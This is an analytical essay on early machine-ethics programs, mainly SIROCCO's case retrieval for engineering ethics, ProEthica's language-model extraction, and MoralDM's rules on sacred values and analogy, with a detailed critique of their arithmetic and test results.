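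McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that different people would often describe the same case differently. One person might leave out the last two facts of the drum case, that the client hires another firm and that this firm removes the material. Another might split a sentence into several facts, add something the text only implies, or choose a different near-synonym from the vocabulary. GREBE, an earlier legal program by Karl Branting, had run into this problem because its case matching could fail when users described similar situations differently. McLaren and Ashley hoped that examples and definitions would keep people consistent and that a flexible search would tolerate the remaining variation.

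The language also loses some of the story. In the original, Technician A knows that someone must notify the authorities if the material is hazardous. The grammar has no conditional, so in the encoded version Technician A knows that the authorities should hear about "the hazard or potential hazard". The missing condition matters because the case is about how much an engineer must do about a mere suspicion.

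Another difficulty arises when engineers enter new problems of their own. Engineer B did not do many things that week, and fact 12 records only one of them. To record it, a person must already sense that the client was owed this information. An engineer without that sense would probably leave the fact out, and SIROCCO would then search without the most important fact in the case. The program requires fewer explicit moral judgments from its users than Truth-Teller did, but it still depends on their ability to notice what might be wrong.

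### From the facts to earlier cases

McLaren and Ashley designed SIROCCO to work in three steps. It quickly searches the whole library, compares the best candidates with the new case in more detail, and then uses what the board did in the matching cases to frame an analysis. They adapted the first two steps, a search that takes little computation followed by a comparison that takes more, from research on analogy, including work by Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner, whose theory of structure mapping also underlies MoralDM.

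For the quick search, the program reduces each case to a "content vector", a list of how many times each fact primitive occurs in it. The vector for the drum case has a count of two for "hires the services of" because the client hires two firms. To compare two cases, the program calculates the dot product of their vectors: it multiplies the two counts for each primitive and adds up the results. It can compute and store the vectors for the library in advance, so the search is very fast. The next table shows the calculation for the drum case and Case 89-7.

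| Fact primitive | Count in 92-6 | Count in 89-7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires the services of | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Knows | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Informs that | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Instructs to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provides limited information to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 |

McLaren and Ashley consider Case 89-7 highly relevant to the drum case. Its score of 10 ranks it fourth among the other 63 cases, high enough for the program to pass it to the next step.

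However, the score is right partly for the wrong reasons. "Informs that" contributes 4 of the 10 points, and the drum case has a count of 2 for it only because the program counts both fact 9, in which the technician informs Engineer B, and fact 12, in which Engineer B does not inform the client. At this stage, then, the program does not distinguish informing someone from failing to inform them. The danger to safety adds nothing to the score because the vector counts only the outermost verb of each fact. Case 89-7 lists a possible hazard as a fact in its own right, but in the drum case the hazard appears only inside other facts, as something the technician knows or believes. Both cases are about engineers who say too little about a danger, yet they match on hiring, knowing, informing, instructing and giving limited information, and not on the danger itself.

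A quick search can be crude if a more careful step follows, but it must not miss relevant cases, because the later steps use only the cases it passes on. McLaren and Ashley estimated that passing on about ten cases would be a good compromise between missing relevant ones and overloading the slower comparison.

That structural comparison concentrates on the most critical facts and considers the order in which they occurred and the types of actors and objects involved. It could therefore distinguish the drum case from one in which an engineer gives a client a sketchy report and learns of a hazard only afterwards. The two cases might have identical counts, but the facts occur in a different order and the second engineer has hidden nothing. Code Instantiations would help by identifying those critical facts.

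In the last step, the program uses the operationalizations stored with the matching cases. If one of them ties the duty to the public to an engineer's silence about a possible hazard, and the new case contains corresponding facts in the same order, the program can suggest the provision on that duty and cite the old case. If the board also ranked that duty above a duty to the client, the program can point out that the same ranking may be relevant. For the drum case, a good result would include Case 89-7 and the provision on public safety, which McLaren and Ashley describe as highly relevant. The quick search finds Case 89-7 but cannot find the provision, because it compares only events.

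As of 1999, McLaren and Ashley had finished only the quick search. They had begun to program the structural comparison, and had designed the analysis but not yet programmed it.

### Testing the search against the board's citations

To test whether the quick search retrieves relevant cases, McLaren and Ashley used the board's citations as an independent measure of relevance. If the board cites the same provisions in two opinions, or cites one opinion in the other, the two cases are probably related.

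McLaren and Ashley used the F-measure to compare provisions. This standard score in information retrieval combines recall and precision. Recall (R) is the proportion of the relevant items that a search finds, and precision (P) is the proportion of the items found that are relevant. The formula is F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R), where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. McLaren and Ashley set β at 2 because they thought shared provisions were much better evidence of relevance than unshared ones were of irrelevance.

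Suppose the board cites provisions A, B, C and D in one case and A, B and E in another. The cases share two provisions, A and B. These are two of the second case's three provisions, so recall is 2/3, and two of the first case's four, so precision is 1/2. The F-measure is 0.625. McLaren and Ashley also gave partial credit when two provisions differed but belonged to the same group, such as the eight they classed as duties to the public.

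For citations between opinions, they treated the library as a network and counted the steps from one case to the other. A direct citation scores 1, a link through a third case scores 1/2, and no link scores 0. The overall measure gives provisions twice the weight of these links. If one of the two imaginary cases cites the other directly, the overlap is (2 × 0.625 + 1) / 3, or 0.75. Without any link, it is about 0.42.

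The test treated each of the 64 cases in turn as new. The program retrieved the ten cases with the highest dot products, and McLaren and Ashley checked how many of the most relevant cases, up to ten, it had found. They repeated this with different thresholds for relevance. Two cases with exactly the same provisions but no link between them score only 0.67, and a link through a third case can raise this to 0.83 at most. At the strictest thresholds, therefore, the test comes close to measuring whether SIROCCO finds the precedents that the board connected with the case.

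McLaren and Ashley tried four versions of the search. One required fact primitives to match exactly. The other three also matched related primitives, such as different ways of working for someone, by grouping them at increasingly general levels. McLaren and Ashley compared all four versions with picking ten cases at random, which on average would recover about 16 percent of any set of relevant cases.

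Exact matching did at least as well as the other versions at every threshold, and significantly better than chance (at the 0.001 level). Its results improved as the definition of relevance became stricter, up to a threshold of about 0.8. This is encouraging, because a search that found only superficial resemblances would not be expected to do better on the cases most closely connected by the board's reasoning.

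Two cases show why the search sometimes failed. Case 70-4 has only seven facts, and the two most critical had no exact match in the library. With a threshold of 0.6, exact matching found none of the relevant cases, while a version that used broader groups found all of them. Case 77-11 has 17 facts, and the many routine ones produced high scores with so many cases that the few critical facts hardly counted, so the search again found nothing relevant. McLaren and Ashley suggested trying broader matches when exact ones give low scores, and using Code Instantiations to give critical facts more weight.

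There are several reasons to be cautious about the overall result. Random selection is a very weak baseline, and the experiment did not include an ordinary text search, which requires no encoding. McLaren and Ashley chose the weights in their relevance measure by informally inspecting the same collection. They also left cases out of the average when nothing in the library was relevant enough, although an engineer with an unusual problem would face this situation. Finally, the people who encoded the facts also recorded the board's conclusions and citations. Someone who has read that the board criticised Engineer B for being less than forthright is more likely to include the fact that Engineer B withheld something. An engineer with a new problem has no such guidance, so the search would probably work less well in practice.

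In a later, more direct test of the central idea, McLaren and Ashley found that SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately when it could use information about operationalizations. This supports their claim that the board's ways of tying principles to facts in one case also apply to other cases. It doesn't show that the principles have no meaning apart from the cases, but a program can find precedents without that stronger claim being true.

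### Why the program only advises

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes SIROCCO as a program that suggests relevant information that can help a person decide whether an engineer acted ethically, but avoids making moral judgments itself. McLaren and Ashley meant it for working engineers and students, and hoped to make it part of a tutoring system.

Unlike Truth-Teller's dilemmas, the cases in SIROCCO's library come with answers, so McLaren could have made the program adopt the conclusion of the closest case. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, he gives three reasons it is hard to make a computer reason about ethics. Abstract principles are poorly suited to formal deduction. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best. The beliefs that people bring to ethical decisions are varied, poorly understood and often bound up with religion.

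These reasons are strong objections to a machine that would settle moral questions in general, but weaker objections to a program that would only predict one professional board's decisions. SIROCCO already avoids deduction by working from cases, and the society has already chosen a code, so nobody has to settle the dispute between Kant and Mill first. A more specific reason against such a program is that engineering problems, unlike lawsuits, can have more than two outcomes. The board may object to how an engineer did something while accepting that it needed doing, and a program that copied "ethical" or "unethical" from an old case would miss this distinction.

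The crudeness of the search is, I think, a better argument than any of these.

A program that treats speaking up and keeping quiet as the same event can still find ten opinions worth reading, because the engineer reading them will quickly see which ones don't fit. The program would be dangerous if it reported the top match's verdict without anyone reading the opinion.

The precedents SIROCCO shows can still influence a user's decision. If it had shown Engineer B only opinions about loyalty to clients, it would have encouraged silence without recommending it. Recall therefore matters ethically as well as technically, because users can dismiss an irrelevant precedent but have no way of noticing that a relevant one is missing. For the same reason, leaving the decision to users protects them from only some of the program's mistakes.

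### Language models and the same board

Language models change the hand encoding of cases more than any other part of SIROCCO. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) presents a system that builds on McLaren's approach and uses the same board's opinions. A language model reads the text of a case and extracts nine kinds of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each kind of thing and its relations to others, limits what the model may produce. A person then reviews and corrects the results.

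The example is Case 24-2, in which an engineer uses AI to write a report and to help draft design documents. The system extracts more than 130 items in three passes, covering the situation, the norms that apply to it, and the order of events. It then identifies conflicts, such as between delivering on time and validating the work, and lists five alternatives the engineer did not pursue, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Finally, it presents a timeline and decision points, with links to the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller had found it lacking in attention to alternatives, and SIROCCO's list of facts had no way to record them.

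The extracted items show why the human review matters. One event is labeled "Client requests AI design", and one action is labeled "Uses AI without verification". But one of the questions NSPE prints for the case is whether the engineer had to tell the client about the AI at all, which would be odd if the client had asked for it. According to these questions, the engineer checked the report thoroughly and reviewed the design at a high level. The labels may just be shorthand in a very short paper, but taken literally, they erase the difference between the report and the design, which the board's separate questions depend on. A reviewer would have to catch this among more than a hundred other items.

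Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports the comparison with text search that the 1999 experiment lacked. The text search used embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Retrieval based on the extracted components found a larger share of the precedents that boards had cited than retrieval based on embeddings of the opinions' sections. This supports McLaren and Ashley's view that representing a case by its roles, actions and sequence of events is useful, even now that software can compare whole texts by meaning. However, embeddings are a modest baseline, and a current language model that read the candidate opinions in full would be a stronger one.

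In a second study, Rauch asked people with engineering training to judge five system-generated views of a case, and they found each one helpful. But people can find an analysis helpful even when it is incomplete or slightly wrong. A stricter test would give engineers unfamiliar cases, let some use the system, and compare how many important provisions and precedents each group missed.

Rauch and Weber also have somewhat different users in mind. SIROCCO was for individual engineers and students, while ProEthica is meant to help ethics committees determine whether a professional acted ethically. A committee can discuss the system's output and has the authority to depart from precedent. But if its members rely on the system to find that precedent, and their opinions then enter the library, a retrieval error could also influence later decisions. Under McLaren's account of principles, that influence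 would gradually change what the principles mean.

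## How MoralDM lets a sacred value override the numbers

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues at Northwestern University wrote MoralDM to make moral decisions itself, as most people would, whereas SIROCCO leaves the decision to the engineer who reads its output. Their main example is a dilemma about famine relief. A convoy of trucks is taking food to a refugee camp in Africa when the person in charge learns that a second camp has even more refugees. Diverting the trucks there would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. In the original experiment, 63 percent of participants refused to divert the convoy, according to Dehghani's 2009 dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, which describes the program most fully.

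A program that only counts lives would divert the convoy, which is not what the majority chose. MoralDM's rule module is supposed to match the majority's choice by treating even large differences in number as small when a sacred value is at stake. (A separate module searches for similar dilemmas that the program has already solved.) However, the arithmetic in the published example doesn't work, and the underlying rules are cruder than the papers' descriptions imply.

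### The experiments behind the program

The convoy dilemma comes from *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, in which Ritov and Baron (1999) tested the proposal that sacred values come from rules about actions. If the proposal is correct, people who hold a value sacred should object much more to harming it by acting than to letting the same harm happen. The dilemmas therefore offer a choice between causing a smaller harm by acting and allowing a larger one by not acting. In one, a road safety program saves 50 lives a year, but the same money could save 200 lives in another area. In another, an office supports a plant with 50 workers but could use the funds to rescue a plant with 500.

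In all three of Ritov and Baron's experiments, sacred values were associated with omission bias, which concerns the difference between acting and not acting, whatever the numbers are. In two of them, people with sacred values also showed a weak tendency to care less about the number of harmful acts. MoralDM relies on this weaker kind of effect, since its sacred values are meant to work by reducing sensitivity to numbers.

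The convoy dilemma also cannot show whether people refuse because they prefer not to act or because they prefer the normal course of events. Leaving the convoy alone satisfies both preferences, because the trucks are already on their way to the first camp. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission Bias, Individual Differences, and Normality*, discuss a suggestion by Prentice and Koehler that omission bias is sometimes confused with a preference for what is normal.

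Dehghani and colleagues took a second set of dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (2007). In one, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In the first version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. Waldmann and Dieterich call this an agent intervention because it redirects the thing that does the harm. In the second version, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which they call a patient intervention because it moves a victim. The other dilemmas involved a train, a virus and a torpedo.

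Waldmann and Dieterich's first experiment had 56 usable participants, all students at the University of Göttingen. Each read either the agent versions or the patient versions of the four dilemmas, because pilot research suggested that people who saw both would notice the similarity and judge them alike. The students rated whether the person in the story should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In every dilemma, they tended to favour acting in the agent version and not acting in the patient version, although the numbers of victims were the same.

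A second experiment tested whether people object to patient interventions because these use someone as a means. Each of 123 students received one of three versions of the train dilemma, in which 10 bus passengers are in danger and acting would harm 2 others instead. Redirecting the train to a side track received a mean rating of 4.85. Redirecting it to a looped track, where the bus with 2 passengers would stop it from reaching the other 10, received 4.74, even though this uses the 2 passengers as a means. Moving the bus with 2 passengers into the train's path received 3.73. Waldmann and Dieterich concluded that people focus on whatever the intervention moves. Someone considering moving a bus compares what happens to its passengers with and without the move, and gives less weight to the 10 people elsewhere.

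Based on these results, MoralDM models how a decision depends on whether the choice involves a sacred value and where in the chain of causes a person intervenes. Both influences are tendencies in groups of people. More than a third of participants would have diverted the convoy, and Ritov and Baron found that people who hold a value sacred are more likely to refuse. But MoralDM stores one set of sacred values for a whole culture and returns one decision for everyone in it.

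### From a story to formal facts

An experimenter first rewrites the dilemma in simplified English because the program cannot read the version given to participants. A language system, EA NLU (Explanation Agent Natural Language Understanding), then helps translate the simplified text into predicate calculus. It parses each sentence separately and displays the possible readings. For a phrase such as "in Africa", the experimenter selects the relation that "in" expresses. The experimenter can also include or exclude whole parses and the meanings of single words (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*).

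The vocabulary comes from ResearchCyc, a large collection of formal facts about everyday objects, people and events from the company Cycorp. MoralDM used a subset of 1.2 million facts in 2008, and 1.4 million by the time of the dissertation. With shorter names for the individual items, part of the encoded convoy story looks like this:

- (isa order1 Ordering-CommunicationAct)
- (performedBy order1 you1)
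- (recipientOfInfo order1 convoy1)
- (cardinality people1 100)

The first three facts record that "you" give an order to the convoy. The last fact gives the size of a group of people, and further facts record that the order causes their deaths. EA NLU also makes an inference that the program needs later. The simplified story mentions saving people by giving an order, so the system looks for something they need saving from and finds the 1,000 expected deaths. It then creates a choice between the order and an item named Inaction, which the story never mentions explicitly.

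Dehghani and colleagues adopted EA NLU partly to reduce tailorability, the risk that modellers encode an example so that the program gets it right. This improves on writing every fact by hand, because other projects used the same system and its vocabulary was not designed for moral dilemmas. However, the person who simplifies the English can still affect the result. In the original, 100 people will die "as a result" of diverting the convoy. The simplified version reads, "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp." Some people might say that famine causes these deaths and the order only fails to prevent them, but the simplified wording rules out this interpretation before the program starts.

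The moral facts leave more room for tailoring, because modellers can add whichever sacred values their examples require even when they use a shared language system. Dehghani and colleagues added a list of sacred values to the knowledge base, including (SacredValue Person Dying), which marks people's deaths as sacred. The ten entries printed in the dissertation cover dying children and medical patients, the extinction of fish, the loss of forests, layoffs of factory workers, and an army operating in a nature reserve. These entries are a strange description of what Americans hold sacred, but they closely match the dilemmas in the tests.

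### Utilities, relations and three rules

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) work through the remaining steps of the convoy example in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. The program first adds up the consequences of each choice. Ordering the convoy to the second camp saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so its utility is 900. Dehghani and colleagues say the same procedure gives −900 for doing nothing, presumably because 1,000 people die and 100 live.

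This counts each group twice. The survival of the 100 adds to the score for doing nothing, and their deaths subtract from the score for the order. The scores therefore differ by 1,800, although the two choices differ by only 900 lives. The double counting doesn't change which choice has the higher utility, but it causes a problem in the next step.

To compare two utilities, the program uses order-of-magnitude reasoning, a rough way of comparing quantities that researchers had already applied to engineering problems. Raiman, who devised one version of it, likened it to weighing things on a coarse balance, which can be more or less precise. MoralDM uses a simplified form of a later and more comprehensive version by Dague. A parameter k, between 0 and 1, sets how coarse the balance is. The program can find three relations between numbers A and B:

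- A is close to B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- A is distant from B if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).
- A is smaller than B in the program's sense if |A| ≤ k × |B|.

If k is 0.2, for example, 90 and 100 are close because they differ by 10 and the limit is 20, but 70 and 100 are distant because they differ by 30. The papers also call distant numbers "orders of magnitude different", which is misleading because two numbers can be distant without one being close to ten times the other. A higher k makes more pairs of numbers count as close, so it represents lower sensitivity to quantity.

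The rule module then applies one of three rules:

- The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the highest utility if there is no sacred value.
- The pure deontological rule chooses inaction if there is a sacred value and the outcomes are not distant.
- The utilitarian-deontological rule chooses the option with the highest utility if there is a sacred value but the outcomes are distant.

In the published example, the program finds a sacred value in the convoy dilemma and raises k from 0 to 1. The higher k is supposed to make the utilities, 900 and −900, close, so the program applies the pure deontological rule and leaves the convoy alone. Without the sacred value, k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have been distant.

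People with sacred values may refuse to trade 100 lives for 1,000 but accept a trade of 100 for a million. The third rule is meant to allow for this, but whether it does depends on how the program sets k.

### Checking the arithmetic

The papers give the starting value of k as 1 − |a/b|, where a and b are the two utilities. With 900 and −900, this gives 0, the value they report. The program then adds ε to k if there is a sacred value and subtracts it if there isn't. The value of ε is k/(1 − k) when k is below ½ and (1 − k)/k otherwise.

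When k is 0, the first formula gives an ε of 0, but the papers use 1 without explaining why. By their formula, the sacred value should have no effect on k.

Setting k to 1 doesn't produce the reported result either. The difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, which exceeds the limit of 900, so the two utilities are still distant. The same would happen with any positive and negative number, because the difference between them is always greater than the larger of their absolute values.

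If the program ignored the minus sign, both utilities would be 900 and their difference would be 0. They would be close even with k at 0, so the sacred value would again make no difference. The problem extends beyond the convoy to any dilemma where doing nothing scores as the exact opposite of acting, because |a/b| is then 1 and k starts at 0, whether the choice is between 100 lives and 1,000 or between 100 and a million. In the road safety dilemma, for instance, Dehghani and colleagues report utilities of 150 and −150.

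The program itself may still have worked, because the rules in Appendix B of Dehghani's dissertation do the calculation differently. They use the two outcomes of a single choice. For the order to divert the convoy, these are 100 deaths, entered as −100, and 1,000 people saved. The starting value of k is 1 − 100/1,000, or 0.9, and ε is about 0.11. A sacred value raises k to about 1.01, slightly above its stated maximum, and without one k falls to about 0.79.

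The table compares the two calculations, with and without the minus signs. Two numbers are close if their difference is no greater than the limit, which is k times the larger number. The first two rows use the values of k that the papers report, 1 with a sacred value and 0 without.

| Numbers compared | Difference | Limit with a sacred value | Result | Limit without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
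| 900 and −900 (papers) | 1,800 | 900 | Distant | 0 | Distant |
| 900 and 900 (papers, no signs) | 0 | 900 | Close | 0 | Close |
| −100 and 1,000 (Appendix B) | 1,100 | 1,011 | Distant | 789 | Distant |
| 100 and 1,000 (Appendix B, no signs) | 900 | 1,011 | Close | 789 | Distant |

Only the last row matches what the designers intended. The appendix omits the rules that calculate the starting k, ε and the final relation, so we can't tell from it whether the program dropped the minus sign. It probably did, or did something equivalent, because otherwise the sacred value could not have changed the result for the convoy.

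Another problem with this version is that any increase in k makes the two counts close, however far apart they are. If a is the smaller count and b the larger, the difference as a fraction of the larger is (b − a)/b, or 1 − a/b, which is also the formula for the starting value of k. So k always starts exactly at the border between close and distant. If diverting the convoy would kill 1 person and save a million, k would start at 0.999999, the sacred value would raise it slightly, and the program would treat 1 and a million as close.

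On this reconstruction, a sacred value always overrides a difference in utility, however large. The utilitarian-deontological rule is meant to make an exception when the difference is large enough, but it has no cases to apply to. When there is no sacred value, the program picks the option with the highest utility without using the order-of-magnitude relation. For the dilemmas discussed here, the order-of-magnitude reasoning therefore has the same effect as a much simpler rule, which is to do nothing if there is a sacred value and otherwise maximise utility.

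Holding k constant for a given population would fix this. The designers introduced k to represent how sensitive people are to quantity, so it should not depend on the quantities in the dilemma. With k at 0.95, the program would refuse to sacrifice 100 people to save 1,000, but would agree to sacrifice 10. Researchers could estimate k from one set of dilemmas and test it on another.

### Why the program does nothing

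The papers describe the pure deontological rule as selecting the choice that doesn't violate a sacred value. The convoy dilemma has no such choice, because people die either way. The printed rule instead returns an option if it involves a sacred value, the outcomes are not distant, and the option is an inaction.

The program checks for a sacred value by tracing what a choice leads to. In the version Dehghani prints for the convoy, it finds that inaction leads to dying, that the ones who die are people (the 1,000 in the second camp), and that people's deaths are on the list. The order leads directly to a rescue, so this check finds no sacred value there, although other rules in the appendix can trace the harm that an action causes. The program can therefore justify leaving the convoy alone by citing the 1,000 people who will die as a result.

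MoralDM's mechanism is close to the opposite of the psychological explanation. Ritov and Baron hypothesize that people refuse because their action would kill the 100, whereas the program reaches the same answer because the last condition in its rule requires an inaction. Its designers wrote this omission bias in directly, and it doesn't follow from anything else the program represents about sacred values.

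Suppose the trucks are still at the depot, and a dispatcher must send them either to a camp where they could save 1,000 people or to one where they could save 100. Most people would presumably choose to save the 1,000. The rule module would not produce a choice, even though the question is easy. The pure deontological rule returns nothing because neither option is an inaction, and the utilitarian rule doesn't apply because there is a sacred value and the outcomes do not count as distant.

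If killing one person would spare a thousand others a minor injury, refusing to kill is the obvious choice, and a clearer example of protecting a sacred value than the convoy is. But minor injuries are not on the list, so doing nothing involves no sacred value, and the pure deontological rule doesn't return it. The utilitarian rule doesn't return it either, because the program counts the people affected without weighing a death against an injury, which gives killing the higher utility. Killing does involve a sacred value, so the utilitarian rule excludes that as well, and the rules as printed would give no answer.

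The designers acknowledge that the rules are incomplete, and people can find these faults only because the rules are explicit and published. Still, the main rule works only when both options threaten a sacred value, which is a serious limitation for a model of such values.

### Which way causes shift the balance

MoralDM also adjusts k according to the causal structure of a dilemma. Waldmann and Dieterich found that people were more willing to harm a few to save many when they did so by redirecting the agent of harm, such as a train. This suggests greater sensitivity to numbers, so a lower k. The publications on MoralDM differ on how to set k both in this case and when people cause harm indirectly, as the table shows.

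| Account | Redirecting the agent of harm, compared with moving a victim | Causing harm indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| *MoralDM* (2008) | Less sensitive to numbers | Less sensitive |
| *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* (2008) | Less sensitive | Less sensitive |
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* (2008) | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
| Dehghani, main text (2009) | More sensitive | Less sensitive |
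| Dehghani, Appendix B (2009) | More sensitive | More sensitive, if the harm is a side effect |

Only the dissertation describes the first adjustment correctly, but its background chapter states Waldmann and Dieterich's finding backwards. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* states the finding correctly in its background section but gets the adjustment wrong. Appendix B also cites Waldmann and Dieterich to justify making the program more sensitive to numbers when harm is a side effect, but their second experiment found no significant difference between ratings for harm as a side effect and harm as a means (4.85 and 4.74).

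On the reconstruction above, an error in the direction of an adjustment would not change the program's decisions. If redirecting a train lowers k by ε and the sacred value raises it by ε, k returns to its starting value, where the two numbers still just count as close. If both adjustments raise k, the numbers count as close by a wider margin. The program does nothing in either case, so it cannot use k to reproduce the contrast that Waldmann and Dieterich found, in which people act in one version and refuse in the other.

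### A survey in Iran and an added rule

Dehghani later gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran, either students at the University of Tehran or people in their last year of preparing for university. Besides the convoy and the two plants, the dilemmas were about causing some fish species to go extinct to save others, and giving up an old forest for a similar but larger one. The table gives the share of respondents who held the value sacred, and what most of those people chose.

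| Dilemma | Held the value sacred | Choice of most people who held it sacred |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 67% | 79% diverted it |
| Fish | 42% | 81% acted |
| Forest | 29% | 89% did nothing |
| Plants | 23% | 85% did nothing |

The forest and plant results agree with MoralDM's original rule. The convoy and fish results contradict it, because most people who held the value sacred chose to act. Many of them said that sacrificing a smaller group of lives to save a larger one is justified. Dehghani took this as evidence of a distinct way of reasoning that is prominent in Iranian culture. People who reason this way hold life sacred, unlike those who merely maximise, but will sacrifice some lives to save more.

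Dehghani then added a "sacrificial" rule to MoralDM. With this rule, if a sacred value is involved, the program chooses an option that includes a sacrifice the culture considers moral. The program then matched the Iranian participants' responses in all four dilemmas.

Dehghani wrote the new rule after the survey showed that the original rule failed for the convoy, so the new rule was fitted to the results. Agreement with the same four results shows that the program can accommodate them, which is useful to know, but a set of rules that anyone can extend will accommodate almost any four yes-or-no answers. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning*, the group had already described writing such rules as time-consuming and error-prone, and suggested extracting them automatically from earlier decisions.

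The new rule also fails to capture the distinction that motivated it. To decide whether an option involves a sacrifice, the program checks whether it has the highest utility and what kind of group it affects, but not whether anyone gives anything up. For the convoy, "sacrifice" therefore just means the option with the highest utility. In the other three dilemmas, most respondents did not hold the value sacred, and Dehghani attributes the majority's answers to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. If the program treated those values as not sacred for Iranians, it chose the highest utility in all four dilemmas, and a program with no concept of a sacred value would have done equally well.

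The new rule explains the results less well for people who did hold the values sacred. As printed, it covers the sacrifice of people but not of fish, so a program that held fish sacred would still refuse to act, whereas 81 percent of the respondents who held fish sacred chose to act. It is also unclear from the printed rules how the new rule takes priority over the old one, which would still return inaction for the convoy. Presumably Dehghani dealt with this in the program.

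The result may also not be specific to Iranians. Dehghani compared it with Ritov and Baron's published findings rather than surveying Americans at the same time with the same questionnaire, and Tanner and Medin had already found that sacred values can go with a preference for acting. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov (2009) again found a link between sacred values and omission bias. They argue that sacred values which forbid omissions are relatively rare because they could create unlimited obligations to act. The Iranian responses challenge that view if they reflect a sense of duty to save the larger group, but less so if the wording or translation simply encouraged people to compare numbers.

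A new dilemma in which letting 50 people die would save 500 jobs could help separate sacrifice from maximising. Someone who only compares the numbers would accept the deaths, but someone who sacrifices a sacred value only to protect other sacred values, as Dehghani describes it, would refuse unless they also held jobs sacred. Only 23 percent of the Iranian respondents held jobs sacred in the dilemma about the two plants. If Dehghani had predicted a refusal before asking a new group of Iranians, their answers could have tested the theory.

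## How MoralDM decides by analogy with earlier cases

MoralDM's rules do not cover every dilemma, so the program also has a module that decides by analogy. The module compares a new dilemma with ones the program has already solved, and copies the decision from those that match well enough. Dehghani and colleagues point out that people also decide this way. For example, American officials considering intervention in Vietnam drew parallels with the Korean War, which China had joined, and worried that China would respond the same way.

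The module therefore automates a kind of casuistry. It identifies similar cases using a method that psychologists had developed to explain analogies in general.

### Matching dilemmas by their structure

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, the theory that people match two situations by their shared relations more than by surface features. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner described in 1989, is a program that implements this theory.

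SME takes descriptions of an old case and a new one. Each description lists things (a convoy, a group of refugees), their attributes (the convoy consists of trucks), and relations between them (you give the convoy an order). Some relations, called higher-order relations, connect whole statements. For example, "the order causes 100 people to die" links the order to an event with its own description.

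In one published example, MoralDM has already solved the road safety dilemma by choosing to leave the money where it is, and must now solve the convoy dilemma. The table shows, in simplified form, how the two cases correspond.

| Road safety (solved) | Convoy (new) |
|---|---|
| Transferring the money | Sending the convoy to the second camp |
| 200 people the transfer would save | 1,000 people the order would save |
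| 50 people who would die because of the transfer | 100 people who would die because of the order |
| Leaving the money where it is | Leaving the convoy alone |
| Decision: leave the money where it is | Decision: none yet |

Money and trucks have little in common, but they play the same role in a pattern of causes and effects. To find such patterns, SME gives each pair of matching items a starting score. When two relations match, they add to the scores of the items they connect, so pairs in a deep causal structure score higher than isolated pairs. SME therefore ranks a mapping that lines up one large connected structure above one that collects unrelated resemblances. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

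The total score measures how similar the two cases are. MoralDM adjusts it for the size of the scenario, because a longer description has more to match.

SME then looks for statements in the old case that have no counterpart in the new one but are connected to parts that do. It fills in the missing counterparts as "candidate inferences". In the table, the decision to leave the money where it is has no counterpart yet, so SME infers a decision to leave the convoy alone. Candidate inferences are only guesses, so a program that uses SME has to select which ones to accept. For instance, the road safety program saves 50 lives every year, and the same mapping might suggest that deaths in the refugee camps also recur every year.

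### Which analogies count

MoralDM compares the new dilemma with every solved one in its memory. It accepts an old case as an analogue only if the similarity score is above 0.45 and the two cases have the same order-of-magnitude relation, meaning that the program treats the outcomes as close in both cases or distant in both. Dehghani added a test of intention in the 2009 version. If the choice in the old case expressed a morally good intention, the matching choice in the new case must express one too.

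Each old case that passes these tests counts as one vote, and the module chooses the option with the most votes. In a tie, it picks the option whose supporting cases have the higher average similarity. Otherwise, a case that scores 0.46 counts as much as one that scores 0.9, so two loosely similar cases can outvote one that is nearly identical to the new dilemma. In Strong's version of casuistry, the decision instead depends on which single paradigm the problem most resembles.

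MoralDM includes the order-of-magnitude test because SME pairs numbers regardless of their size. If diverting the convoy would kill 1 person and save a million, SME would still map the dilemma onto the road safety case in much the same way. But if the earlier reconstruction of MoralDM's arithmetic is correct, a sacred value always makes the outcomes count as close, and Dehghani says that all the test dilemmas involve sacred values. The test could then reject an analogue only where the program had failed to recognise one of those values.

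The two versions also handle disagreements between the rules and the analogy module differently. The 2008 version always follows the rules, so analogy affects the decision only when the rules give no answer. The 2009 version follows the analogy if the old case closely resembles the new one. If only the rules or only the analogy module gives an answer, both versions use it.

### The test scores

In these tests, "correct" means matching the majority's choice. The first test used four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich and four from Ritov and Baron. The second used all 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron's first experiment.

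| Test | Whole program correct | Rules correct | Analogy correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dilemmas from both sources | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 dilemmas from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |

In the first test, the analogy module failed on the first dilemma because its memory was still empty. It failed on two others because their causal structure differed too much from the stored cases. In one of these, a torpedo will kill six soldiers unless someone destroys it, but destroying it would kill three soldiers elsewhere.

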